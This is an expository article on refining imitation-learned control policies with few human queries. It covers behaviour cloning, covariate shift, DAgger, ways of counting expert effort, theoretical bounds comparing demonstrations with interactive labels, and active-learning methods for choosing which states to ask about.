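# Refining imitation-learned policies with few human queries

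## What a human query is and how DAgger uses it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person or a program that already does the task well. Engineers use the method for vehicles, robot arms and game-playing programs, where showing the right behaviour is easier than writing the control rules by hand. In interactive imitation learning, the learner also tries the task itself, and the expert helps with the situations that come up. That help takes someone's time, and much of the research is about how little help is enough.

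### Steering by example

Steering a car is a standard example of a sequential decision problem, in which each action helps determine the next state. Many times a second, a controller receives the state, here a camera image of the road and perhaps the speed, and returns an action, the steering angle. The number of decisions in one run is the horizon, H. Kieto (2026) points out in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* that the horizon grows quickly, since a one-minute drive at 20 decisions a second takes 1,200 decisions. The rule that maps each state to an action is the policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network.

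A demonstration is one full run by the expert, stored as pairs of states and actions. Behaviour cloning (BC) trains the policy only on these pairs. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct answers. Training adjusts the network until its answers are close to the expert's. For a steering angle, error is commonly measured as the squared difference between the policy's angle and the expert's, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*.

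The method can work with little data. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described ALVINN, a small network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network mapped a 30 by 32 pixel image to one of a range of steering directions. It trained for about five minutes while a person drove the van at about four miles per hour, and could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

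### How a small error grows

Pomerleau also noticed that the recordings lacked examples of a car off course. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the data contain many images taken from there and none taken from half a metre to the left with the car pointing at the verge.

Suppose the trained policy steers slightly too far left on a bend. The error is harmless in itself, but the next image differs a little from anything in the demonstrations, so the policy's next steering command is likely to be a little worse. As the car drifts further, the images look even less like the demonstrations. A few seconds later the car is on the verge, and the training data contain no example of steering back onto the road.

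The gap between the states in the demonstrations and the states the policy reaches is called covariate shift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists it among the main obstacles to trusting a cloned policy. BC minimises the average error over the expert's states, but the passengers are affected by the average error over the policy's own states. The first mistake can come from too little data, and Santana adds sensor noise, chance events in the environment, networks too small to represent the expert's rule, and sloppy demonstrations as other sources. In the worst case, the total loss from such mistakes grows with the square of the horizon, and the proofs about querying start from this result.

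How much a single mistake matters depends on the task. An expert who takes the wheel after one bad action can easily straighten the car on a wide, empty road, but on a cliff road the car may already have gone over the edge. Recoverability, written μ, is the largest loss in performance that one wrong action can cause if the expert acts from then on. A small μ means that the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss.

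Some methods supply the missing states without querying a human. Pomerleau's software made 14 extra copies of each image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to six degrees, and calculated a corrected steering direction for each. This worked because the camera's position was known and a simple model could calculate how to steer back to the driver's path, but no such formula exists for a robot folding a towel.

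The other way is to collect broader demonstrations, which is a serious alternative to asking. Kieto worked in CARLA, a driving simulator, and reports that about seven minutes of manual driving already gave a policy that followed the road, though roughly one run in ten ended in a collision. The final policy learned from 448 recordings of the simulator's autopilot, about 3.3 hours of driving, many of them starting slightly off the lane centre. It then drove for hours without a collision. The car was alone on the road, and these are Kieto's own observations rather than results from a controlled benchmark. They do show that BC does not necessarily fail when the horizon is long, though not how to tell in advance which demonstrations will be broad enough. Error on the recorded data is a poor guide. Kieto's policy differed from the expert's steering by only about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, and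 Kieto warns that this figure alone does not establish that a policy can drive.

### The DAgger loop

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed to let the learner's own driving choose the states and to let the expert supply the actions. They named the method DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation. In the steering example it goes like this:

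1. The expert drives, and BC on these demonstrations gives a first policy.
2. The current policy drives one or more runs while the computer stores every state it reaches.
3. For each stored state the expert gives the action that would have been right there. One such request is a query, and the answer is a label.
4. The new pairs join all the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. Training on the whole collection gives the next policy, and the loop returns to step 2.

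If the first policy drifts onto the verge, the expert labels those images with a turn back towards the road, so the second policy is trained on examples of the situation where the first failed. The second policy may fail somewhere else, and the next round collects labels there. The old pairs stay in the dataset, so it gradually comes to cover the states that the learner is likely to meet. After a fixed number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

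The first policies can be so bad that they spend most of a run in places a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues therefore allow the expert to drive part of the time in each round. With π* for the expert and π̂ᵢ for the policy learned so far, the driver in round i is the mixture

πᵢ = βᵢ π* + (1 − βᵢ) π̂ᵢ

where the mixing weight βᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The formula looks like an average of two steering angles, but it stands for a coin flip at every step, as Santana explains: with probability βᵢ the expert's action moves the car, and otherwise the policy's action does. The usual start is β₁ = 1, a round of pure demonstration. The weight can then fall by a constant factor, for instance 1, 0.5, 0.25, or drop to zero straight away, and Ross and colleagues found that the immediate drop often works best in practice. Their theory requires only that the average weight over all rounds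 tend to zero. Otherwise the data would go on describing a car that the expert keeps rescuing.

The coin flip has no effect on the number of labels. In a 200-step run with β at 0.25, the expert's action moves the car in about 50 steps, but the expert still has to label all 200. DAgger therefore needs one label per state visited, for a total of rounds times runs per round times steps per run. In the original kart-racing experiment, one lap required about 1,000 labels, and training ran for 20 rounds.

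The original DAgger algorithm also asks for labels in states where the policy was right, because it cannot tell which states those are until it receives the answers. Training is also meant to lower the average error over the states the learner visits, and leaving out the easy ones would change which states that average covers. Even so, many of the answers are repetitive. In Kieto's training set, 89 per cent of the samples came from straight driving, although the collection procedure had balanced the recordings between left turns, right turns and going straight. A person labelling a similar drive step by step would mostly write "straight ahead".

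According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), relabelling every sample is too much work for a human expert in robotics, and the expert in DAgger has usually been another algorithm. Relabelling is also awkward for people. In a driving task, for example, they have to choose steering angles for a car that does not respond to them. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, note that people find it hard to judge the right action in an unfamiliar state unless they can act in it.

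### Other ways to help

A label is the smallest form of help, in which the expert gives an action for one state but does not control what happens next. In an intervention, or takeover, the expert takes the controls for part of the run and then hands them back. The recorded actions start from a state the policy reached and show the whole recovery, with the car responding as the expert expects. After the first few actions, however, the expert's driving determines the states, so a takeover gives less information than DAgger's labels about where the policy would have gone next. In a full demonstration, the expert drives the entire run, so none of the states come from the policy's own driving.

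Approval is a different kind of query, in which the system proposes a plan and the person accepts or rejects it. In *ERUPT* (2025), a toolkit for planning robot motion in extended reality, a virtual robot moves along the planned path while the operator checks, for instance, how close it passes to nearby objects. The operator can then press a button to send the path to the real robot. One press approves the whole path, but a rejection does not show what the robot should have done instead.

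A newer system fills that gap by combining approval with takeover. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that overlays the policy's next 30 actions (1.5 seconds of motion) on the workspace and updates the preview every half second. The operator does nothing if the motion looks acceptable and takes over otherwise. Training then pairs each rejected motion with the one the operator carried out from the same state. One of their two policies was a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs movements.

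These forms of help also serve different purposes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes between taking control, which prevents harm; a corrective action, which gives the learner a target; and approval, which authorises a change. A driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a wall prevents harm even if no one trains on the recording.

A system also needs a rule, called the gate, for when the expert steps in. It is human-gated if the expert decides and robot-gated if the system does, which largely determines whether the expert has to keep watch.

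### Counting the effort

An expert budget limits the expert's effort, and it means little without a unit. Labels and expert actions are the easiest to count, since they are rows in a file. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares methods at matched budgets of expert actions. Other papers count interventions, or the share of a run under human control. *I3L* (2026), a study of mobile robots, defines three measures: the number of takeovers, their length in seconds, and the fraction of frames in which a person was in control.

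Counts of this kind miss the cost of being interrupted. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the supervisor's burden as

burden = L × context switches + expert actions

where L is the time needed to switch between human and robot control, measured in steps. Each takeover needs two switches, one in and one out. Ten takeovers of two actions cost 20L + 20, and two takeovers of ten actions cost 4L + 20. Both supply 20 actions, but with L at 10 steps the first arrangement costs 220 and the second 60.

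The formula leaves out time spent watching, which is reasonable when the robot calls for help by itself. When a person has to stay at the screen, the omitted time can be large, and papers differ on whether to count it. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) has an installer take part in real time in three-hour training runs but counts only the steps under the installer's control as human effort. *Zetta-RSR* (2026) counts all the supervision time, including stretches when the operator did nothing. Recorded data can also understate a demonstrator's work. In the same paper, 600 demonstrations contained 24 hours of motion but took 64 person-hours to collect, including preparation, resets and breaks.

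Expert actions can also differ in quality and cost. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised simulated robots. For all eight, interventions had a higher cost than demonstrations, relative to the shortest way of doing the task, and the human's action was better than the robot's in only about 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. The theory of querying handles such differences with a cost ratio, C, which is the cost of one interactive label divided by the cost of one state-action pair from a demonstration.

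A low count can also result from withholding help the robot needs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may save money, but that without that help the robot can become unsafe or leave the task unfinished.

### One run of 200 steps

Here are four ways an expert can help with a 200-step drive. The expert can drive the whole way. The policy can drive while the expert labels every state, as in a DAgger round with β = 0. The expert can watch the policy for 160 steps and take over for the last 40. Or the expert can label only five states picked by a selective learner.

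| Form of help | Actions supplied | Steps at the controls | Steps only watching | Separate calls on attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| DAgger round | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Takeover, last 40 steps | 40 | 40 | 160 | 1 |
| Five selected labels | 5 | 0 | 0 | up to 5 |

The five labels require by far the fewest actions from the human, and the takeover requires the second fewest. But the takeover keeps the human at the screen for 200 steps, as long as the demonstration does, and yields only a fifth as much data. A study that counted only interventions would record zero human effort for the DAgger round.

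Interruptions change the order again. Suppose the run pauses for each of the five questions, and the person needs L steps to turn to the screen and L more to return to other work. The questions then take 5 × (2L + 1), or 10L + 5, steps of the person's time, against 2L + 200 for the demonstration. The two are equal when L is about 24 steps, or roughly five seconds at five decisions a second. For anyone who switches more slowly, driving the whole route takes less time than answering five questions. If the system can call the person for the final 40 steps, nobody has to watch, and that takeover takes 2L + 40 steps. This is less time than the five questions take if L is more than about 4.4 steps, which is less than a second.

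The comparison reverses if the five states can wait until after the run. The expert can then judge them all in one sitting, for a total of 2L + 5, the lowest on the list. The drawbacks are that nobody is there during the run to keep the car off the verge, and that the expert must judge from recordings.

When the cost ratio C is 40, five labels take as much human effort as a 200-step demonstration. Whenever C is above 1, a DAgger round takes more effort than a demonstration of the same length, so it is worthwhile only if the states it covers are more useful.

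These figures are all for one round, and the policy learns different things from each kind of round. The demonstration adds 200 more views from the middle of the road. The DAgger labels cover wherever the policy went, including the verge, and the takeover shows one way back from it. If each of the selective learner's five labels per run helps no more than one of DAgger's 200, it needs 40 runs to catch up and saves no labelling. Any saving has to come from the rule that picks the five, because a poor rule can pick only views of straight road.

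## Proofs about how much asking the expert can save

Asking the expert saves effort only if a label in a state the learner reached improves the policy more than another state-action pair from a demonstration. To compare the two, theorists work out how fast the performance gap shrinks as the expert does more work. This gap is the expert's expected total reward over a run minus the policy's. Results since 2011 appear to conflict, largely because theorists count the expert's work in different units.

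### The quadratic and the linear bound

Suppose that each step of a run can cost at most one point, and that a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Over H steps, the chance that the policy leaves the expert's path at all is at most Hε. After that the demonstrations offer no guidance, and the policy may lose a point at every remaining step, of which there are at most H. The gap is therefore at most

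H × Hε = H²ε

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy averages 0.1 errors per run on the expert's path, yet the bound on the gap is 10 points. In some tasks the actual gap is of this order. Ross and colleagues cite one in which each prediction takes the previous output as its input, so an error persists until a second error cancels it. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes gives about 4.7 for these values of H and ε.

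Now suppose that the policy has the same error rate ε on the states it reaches itself, which is what DAgger trains for. Ross and colleagues proved that the gap is then at most

μHε

where μ is recoverability, the largest loss from a single wrong action. Their proof compares a series of shared runs. Let J(t) be the expected cost when the policy drives the first t steps and the expert finishes the run. J(0) is then the expert's own cost and J(H) is the policy's, and the gap splits into H small differences:

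J(H) − J(0) = [J(1) − J(0)] + [J(2) − J(1)] + … + [J(H) − J(H − 1)]

The middle terms all cancel, so this is a telescoping sum. In both runs in a bracket, the policy drives before step t and the expert drives after it. The runs differ only in who acts at step t, in a state the policy reached. If the policy and the expert would choose the same action there, the bracket is zero; otherwise the extra cost is at most μ, because the expert drives from then on. Each bracket is therefore at most μ times the chance of a wrong action at that step, and those chances add up to Hε over the whole run.

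With μ = 2 and the other numbers as before, the bound falls from 10 points to 0.2. The ratio between the two bounds is H/μ, so the advantage is largest in long tasks where a single mistake does little harm. Ross and colleagues note that μ stays small when the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of state it would have been in without the mistake. On a cliff road μ can be as large as H, which makes the two bounds equal.

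However, both bounds take the error rate ε as given. They compare two policies that have this error rate on different states, but don't show how many labels each policy needs to reach it. Ross and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger with finite data requires on the order of μ²H² rounds, which is 40,000 for μ = 2 and H = 100. They expected a sharper analysis to require fewer, and their kart-racing experiment used 20, so the guarantee is too loose to help set a label budget.

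### Cloning with the logarithmic loss

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) worked out how many demonstrations BC with the logarithmic loss needs to reach a given gap. For each recorded step, this loss is log(1/q), where q is the probability the policy gives the expert's action. It is already a common training loss for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions.

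Let N be the number of demonstrations, R the largest total reward a run can earn, and B the number of candidate policies that training chooses from. If the expert is deterministic and is one of the candidates, the gap is at most of order

R log B / N

The horizon does not appear explicitly, but if each step is worth up to one point, then R = H and the gap grows in proportion to the horizon, not to its square.

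The improvement comes from analyzing whole runs. Let p be the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in a run. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so p is the same whether the policy or the expert chooses the actions. The proof therefore doesn't need to convert an error bound on the expert's states into one on the policy's states, which is the step that introduced the extra factor of H. The policy loses no reward in a run without disagreement and at most R in any other run, so its expected reward is at most Rp below the expert's.

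The bound on p has a short proof for a list of deterministic candidates. The logarithmic loss is infinite for a candidate that contradicts a single recorded action, so the winner must match all N demonstrations. A candidate with disagreement probability p matches them all with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). Among B candidates, it is therefore unlikely that any with p well above log B / N matches every demonstration. Foster and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers randomised policies.

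The quadratic bound can be very pessimistic when a policy's errors are concentrated in a few runs. For example, a policy that is perfect in 99 runs out of 100 and wrong at every step of the other has an error rate of 0.01, so for H = 100 the quadratic bound allows a gap of 100 points. But the policy loses at most 100 points in one run out of 100, so the true gap is at most 1 point.

Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on this rate in general. For any N and H, they construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate experts, in which a single wrong action lowers the score by at most one point (μ = 1). After N runs, every algorithm has a gap of at least a constant times H/N for one of the two experts, even if the algorithm chooses the actions during the runs and the expert labels every state. DAgger therefore has no general advantage over BC when a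 labelled run and a demonstration take the same expert effort.

The two main assumptions behind this result are that the expert is one of the candidates (realizability) and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural-network policies do. If training instead fits a separate policy for each step, log B grows with H, and a version of DAgger has a bound that is better than BC's by a factor of R/μ.

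The experiments in the same paper fit the theory, but under favourable conditions. Foster and colleagues varied the horizon in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game Beamrider, and found that the gap did not grow with the horizon when rewards were rescaled to a constant total. Each learner had the same network architecture as its expert, so realizability held by construction, which nobody can arrange when the expert is a person.

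### Where interaction still helps

Foster and colleagues themselves describe several exceptions. In one constructed two-step task, the expert's behaviour at the first step is random and very complicated, while the right correction at the second step is simple. A learner with only demonstrations has to copy the complicated behaviour. DAgger can learn the correction without copying that behaviour, so the number of runs it needs does not depend on how complicated the first step is.

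Another task from Foster and colleagues contains a state that reveals which of two possible experts the learner has. Neither expert visits that state, so it is missing from the demonstrations, and ordinary DAgger does not look for it. An algorithm that deliberately visits that state can identify the expert after a few runs. Another exception is when experts can rate every available action instead of naming one. Foster and colleagues call their constructions somewhat contrived and use them only to show that these benefits are possible.

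They left open how interaction compares with demonstrations when no candidate policy matches the expert. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies that case for a learner trained to copy a teacher model. If the ratio of the two models' likelihoods for whole trajectories is bounded, learning from the teacher's trajectories avoids the extra samples that online learning with action labels needs. A poor match between learner and expert therefore does not by itself make asking the better choice.

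Noise in the expert's actions makes a stronger case for asking. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers an expert who sometimes acts at random, and a learner that should do as well as the expert would without those slips. Learning from recordings alone can then require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon. One can see why from an expert who slips in 5 per cent of steps. Only about one 100-step run in 170 contains no slip, so the states a flawless run would reach late in the task may be almost absent from the recordings. With queries on the learner's own runs, and with a known type of noise, the number of rounds grows only as

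H² log B / (g²(1 − η)²)

where g is the target gap and η is the noise level. Raising η from zero to one half multiplies the requirement by four. Human experts do slip, though not necessarily in the independent, known way that this formula assumes.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, July 2026) generalized the two-step example into a result about what the learner has to represent. BC and DAgger both need a network that can express the expert's choice of actions, and some of those choices are arbitrary. A driver passing an obstacle on an empty road may go left or right for no important reason, yet copying that habit exactly could require a large network. The expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward for taking an action and then following the expert, can be much simpler because its value is the same for both routes.

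Their algorithm, OVI, learns from expert actions without ever observing a reward. It handles the steps of a task in order, from first to last:

1. The policy learned so far runs up to the current step, and the expert names an action in the state it reaches. This happens many times.
2. From a set of candidate value functions, the algorithm picks the one that most favours the expert's answers over the policy's present choices.
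3. The policy then gives more probability to actions that this function rates highly, and the algorithm repeats the last two operations.

Eventually the expert's answers and the policy's differ little under every candidate function. If the true value function is among the candidates, the policy must then be nearly as good as the expert at that step.

Viano and colleagues also proved that demonstrations cannot replace the queries here. They constructed two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions. Without interaction, any learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. OVI solves the same tasks with one query in a state that the expert never visits. Knowing the reward function instead of the value function is not enough, even with interaction, because the learner still does not know which actions lead to the rewarding states.

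This is an advantage in principle, but the guaranteed bound on the number of queries can be very large. It contains the factor H⁵Q⁴/g⁴, where Q is the largest total reward and g is the target gap. For H = Q = 100 and g = 1, that factor alone is 10¹⁸. A variant called OVI+ reduces it to 10¹⁰.

The practical evidence comes from four small simulated control tasks, with 50 repetitions. The expert network had 64 units in each of two layers, and the learners had between 2 and 64. The methods without interaction received ten demonstrations, and the others received ten rounds of labels on their own runs. When the learner was as large as the expert, BC and DAgger both did well, as Foster and colleagues would predict. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI outperformed them at every size. DAgger also queried the expert, so queries alone were not enough to make the small networks perform well,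 and the gain came from combining queries with value functions.

### Counting single labels

In the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, a DAgger run with 100 labels counts the same as a run with one label. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count each label separately. Their algorithm, STAGGER (State-wise DAgger), takes one label from each run. The current policy completes a run, the computer picks one visited state at random, the expert labels it, and training updates the policy before the next run. STAGGER keeps the policies from all rounds, and its final policy picks one of them at random for each new run. STAGGER does not look for informative states, though doing so can save more labels under stronger assumptions.

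After N queries, the gap is at most of order

μH log B / N

This is the linear bound of Ross and colleagues with log B / N in place of ε. Each label comes from a fresh run, so N labels count as N separate pieces of evidence. In the guarantee for BC, N is the number of whole runs, so the H pairs in a demonstration together count as one piece of evidence.

C is the cost of a label relative to that of a demonstrated pair, so the money for N queries would buy CN/H demonstrations. With that many demonstrations, the bound for BC is of order RH log B / (CN). STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ.

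Suppose that H = R = 100, μ = 2 and log B = 10, and that the target gap is 1. BC needs R log B = 1,000 demonstrations, or 100,000 pairs. STAGGER needs μH log B = 2,000 queries. The costs are equal at C = 50, which is R/μ. If a person driving makes five decisions a second, each demonstrated pair takes 0.2 seconds, so asking is cheaper as long as one label takes less than ten seconds. The result depends heavily on how costly a mistake is:

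| Recoverability μ | Queries for STAGGER | Demonstrated pairs for BC | Break-even C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

These figures compare upper bounds without their constants, so they do not show that BC needs 100,000 pairs. Including the constants can change the result substantially. If each method may fail with a probability of 5 per cent, the full bound of Li and Zhang gives about 3,200 queries. The full bound of Foster and colleagues, which has a leading factor of 8, gives about 1.1 million pairs and a break-even near 340. For the same task and training method, the short proof for deterministic candidates gives 130,000 pairs and a break-even near 41.

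This is consistent with the lower bound per run. In the example with μ = 2, STAGGER makes 2,000 runs to collect its 2,000 labels, twice as many as the 1,000 demonstrations BC needs. Li and Zhang also analysed a version in which the expert labels whole runs, and its guarantee only matches that of BC. The saving therefore depends on runs taking little effort compared with labels. Li and Zhang ignore the effort of making runs, which is reasonable in a simulator, but with a physical robot someone may have to reset the scene 2,000 times.

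One experiment supports the idea that the source of a label matters. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), behavior cloning (BC) with 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs succeeded in 66.7 per cent of test scenes. Training on the learner's own states raised this to 87.8 per cent with the same number of labels. BC reached only 78.8 per cent with more than four times as many labels from the teacher's runs.

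### A few demonstrations and three questions

Most projects have some demonstrations before they start querying the expert. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, discards every candidate policy that contradicts the demonstrations, then runs STAGGER on the rest. They prove that it does not do much worse than using only the demonstrations or only the queries, whichever is better, although the part of the guarantee that covers the demonstrations may include an extra factor of up to H.

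They also built a task in which the combination needs far less than either source. It resembles a walk along a cliff:

- The expert normally walks along the edge, which consists of many different states. Any wrong action there leads to a fall, and the run cannot recover.
- Now and then, chance moves the walker onto a safe slope, which consists of an even larger number of states. The expert's action leads from there back to the edge.
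- A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, which is a single state. A walker who does not know the way out stays there until the run ends.

The expert never makes a mistake on the slope, so the demonstrations never show the rest area. A BC policy therefore has to learn the right action for nearly every state on the slope, but the demonstrations rarely visit the slope. Without demonstrations, STAGGER starts with policies that make the walker fall off the edge almost immediately, so most of its queries are then about a walker who has already fallen. Li and Zhang show that each query adds, on average, at most 2/H new states on the edge. With H = 100, each new state takes at least 50 queries on average.

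WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations. It then walks safely until it reaches the slope, where it makes a mistake and lands in the rest area. One label there teaches it the way out. In the proof, each of the first three queries has a more than 40 per cent chance of concerning the rest area. With probability above one half, all the necessary events occur and the policy earns as much as the expert. With S states in total, this takes roughly on the order of S/H demonstrations and at most three queries. BC can still fall far short of the expert after a number of demonstrations proportional to S, as can STAGGER after a number of queries proportional to HS.

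Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps per run. BC still did badly after its demonstrations had covered 80 per cent of the slope. WARM-STAGGER did much better than either source alone when it started with 800 demonstrated pairs, but with only 200 it still had to explore the edge first. The number of queries is very low because a thousand different errors all lead to the same place, so one answer repairs them all. If each error led somewhere different, the expert would have to answer many more queries.

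### Tests on four simulated robots

Li and Zhang then compared the methods on Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, four standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each, the policy controls the joints of a simulated body for up to 1,000 steps. The experts were trained networks that always gave the same action in the same state. They ran each comparison ten times.

STAGGER usually needed fewer labels than BC to reach the same performance. On several tasks it matched or beat BC with half as many labels, and the authors suggest it could still be worthwhile on Walker2D if a label cost three times as much as a demonstrated pair. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, which were easier to learn. Savings of two or three times are useful, but much smaller than the factor of 50 in the worked example.

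The hybrid tests used a fixed total of 400 labels for Ant and Hopper and 1,200 for HalfCheetah and Walker2D. WARM-STAGGER used an eighth, a quarter or half of these labels for demonstrations. When both kinds of label took equal effort, it did about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. When an interactive label took twice as much effort, WARM-STAGGER did better than either source alone if the share of demonstrations suited the task. The results do not show how to choose that share in advance.

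Some of the difference may come from how BC received its data. Li and Zhang gave BC the expert's pairs in order, one run after another. Since a run can last 1,000 steps, 400 pairs may come from less than half of a single demonstration, whereas 400 STAGGER labels come from 400 separate runs. The comparison therefore mixes the possible benefit of labelling the learner's own states with that of spreading labels over many runs. A third group, trained on single pairs from many different demonstrations, would have separated the two.

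### Continuous actions

Li and Zhang acknowledge that their proofs assume a fixed list of possible actions, while the MuJoCo policies output continuous joint commands. The earlier proofs are also affected by continuous actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that both the quadratic bound and the logarithmic-loss result depend on how often the policy picks exactly the same action as the expert. A learned steering angle may be within a hundredth of a degree of the expert's and still almost never equal it. The probability p of at least one disagreement in a run is then 1, so the bound Rp is useless.

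Simchowitz and colleagues prove that matching the expert closely in training may not be enough, because small errors can grow. They construct systems in which disturbances die out quickly by themselves and also die out under the expert's control. Even in these systems, the error in use of a smooth policy learned from demonstrations alone can exceed its training error by a factor of order 1.05ᴴ, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

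The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would make the other unstable, so a policy that closely copies the recorded behaviour will fail in at least one of them. If the system can also be unstable without control, no method that learns only from such demonstrations can avoid the exponential growth. Plain behaviour cloning is safe, however, when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

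In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that two common techniques prevent the exponential growth in error without the queries that DAgger makes on the learner's runs. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before observing the state again. This works if the system is stable by itself, as many robot arms are when a low-level controller tracks the commanded position.

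The other technique is to add random noise to the expert's commands during some of the demonstrations. Software alters each command before the machine carries it out, but records the action the expert intended, so the recordings show how the expert corrects the resulting drift. The theorem uses an equal mix of clean and noisy runs, and with this mix the factor between training error and error in use grows only in proportion to the horizon. The theorem requires the expert and the system to respond smoothly to small changes. Kieto's recordings, many of which began away from the lane centre, served a similar purpose.

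In the MuJoCo experiments, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah. On Humanoid, a more complex simulated body, DAgger could do worse than noise injection because its early policies visited unhelpful states. Action chunking greatly improved performance on a simulated tool-hanging task but ruined it on HalfCheetah, which is not stable by itself.

For continuous control, the theory strongly supports collecting states away from the expert's usual path, but gives less support for collecting them by querying the expert. Disturbing the expert during demonstrations is not always practical, and Zhang and colleagues mention that it may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. They also left open how much repeated interaction would add once the demonstrations contain such disturbances.

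## Proofs about choosing which states to ask about

STAGGER queries states at random, so many of its queries may be about straight road. Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose queries better. It assumes that unlabelled cases are easy to get and labels are hard to get, so the learner looks through many cases and asks about only a few. Theorists judge such a learner by its label complexity, the number of labels it needs to reach a given error rate ε.

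### Searching by halves

Suppose a driver brakes whenever the gap to the car in front is below some fixed distance, and a learner has 1,000 recorded gaps without labels. The learner can sort the gaps and ask whether the driver would brake at the middle one. If so, the driver also brakes at every shorter gap, so the threshold must lie in the upper half. Ten such questions place the threshold between two neighbouring gaps. A learner that asks about gaps at random needs on the order of 1,000 labels for the same precision, because it has to hit the few gaps near the threshold by luck. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses thresholds of this kind as the standard illustration. The number of labels needed to reach error ε grows with 1/ε when the gaps are chosen at random, but only with log(1/ε) when they are chosen well.

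Halving does not work for every rule. Suppose instead that the driver goes straight on at 999 of 1,000 junctions and turns at one. Each answer of "straight on" rules out only one junction, so the learner may need 999 questions. The star number is the largest number of cases that can each be the lone exception. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) found clear savings when the star number is far below d/ε, where d measures how varied the candidate rules are. In the junction example, with ε = 0.001, the star number and d/ε are about equal, and choosing which junctions to ask about saves no questions.

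A more general method than halving goes through the unlabelled cases in turn and asks the expert about a case only if two candidate rules that fit all earlier answers disagree about it. The number of queries this saves depends on the disagreement coefficient. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) explains that the problem is easy if good candidate rules disagree on only a small fraction of the cases. If the coefficient is finite and one candidate matches the expert exactly, the number of labels needed again grows only with log(1/ε).

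### The falling bicycle

An active learner needs a supply of unlabelled cases like the ones it will face later. Unlabelled photographs are easy to collect, but Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, pointed out that suitable cases are harder to collect in control tasks, because the relevant states are the ones the expert visits. To find out where the expert would be at step 30, the learner has to ask for about 30 actions. Collecting unlabelled states this way therefore requires as many expert actions as collecting demonstrations.

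The learner can waste queries if it instead makes up states at random and asks about those where its candidate policies disagree most. Judah and colleagues give the example of a bicycle that is already certain to fall in many of the made-up states. The candidates may well disagree there, since no training example is similar, but no answer can prevent the crash, and a human expert would find the questions pointless. In *Active Imitation Learning* (2014), Judah, Fern and colleagues later tested two methods that drew equally from all possible states. Almost all of the queries were about a bicycle that had fallen or could not be saved.

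### Active forward training and RAIL

Judah and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the unlabelled states from the learner's own runs in a simulator. They built on forward training, a method from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and called their version active forward training. It learns a separate policy for each step:

1. The active learner asks about starting states until it has a policy for step 1 with an error rate of at most ε.
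2. The simulator runs this policy for one step from many starting points. The active learner asks about a few of the resulting states to get a policy for step 2.
3. The simulator runs both policies in order to produce the states for step 3, and so on up to step H.

The simulated runs need no expert, so only the chosen queries take effort. Ross and Bagnell had already proved that the performance gap is at most H²ε. For a target gap of g, the error rate at each step must therefore be at most g/H², and the whole task takes

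H × N(g/H²)

labels, where N(ε) is the label complexity of the active learner.

For H = 50 and g = 1, the required error rate is 1/2,500. Random labelling takes about 2,500 labels per step, or 125,000 in total. Active learning can take about log₂ 2,500 = 11.3 labels per step, or 564 in total. These label counts leave out constants and the size of the candidate set.

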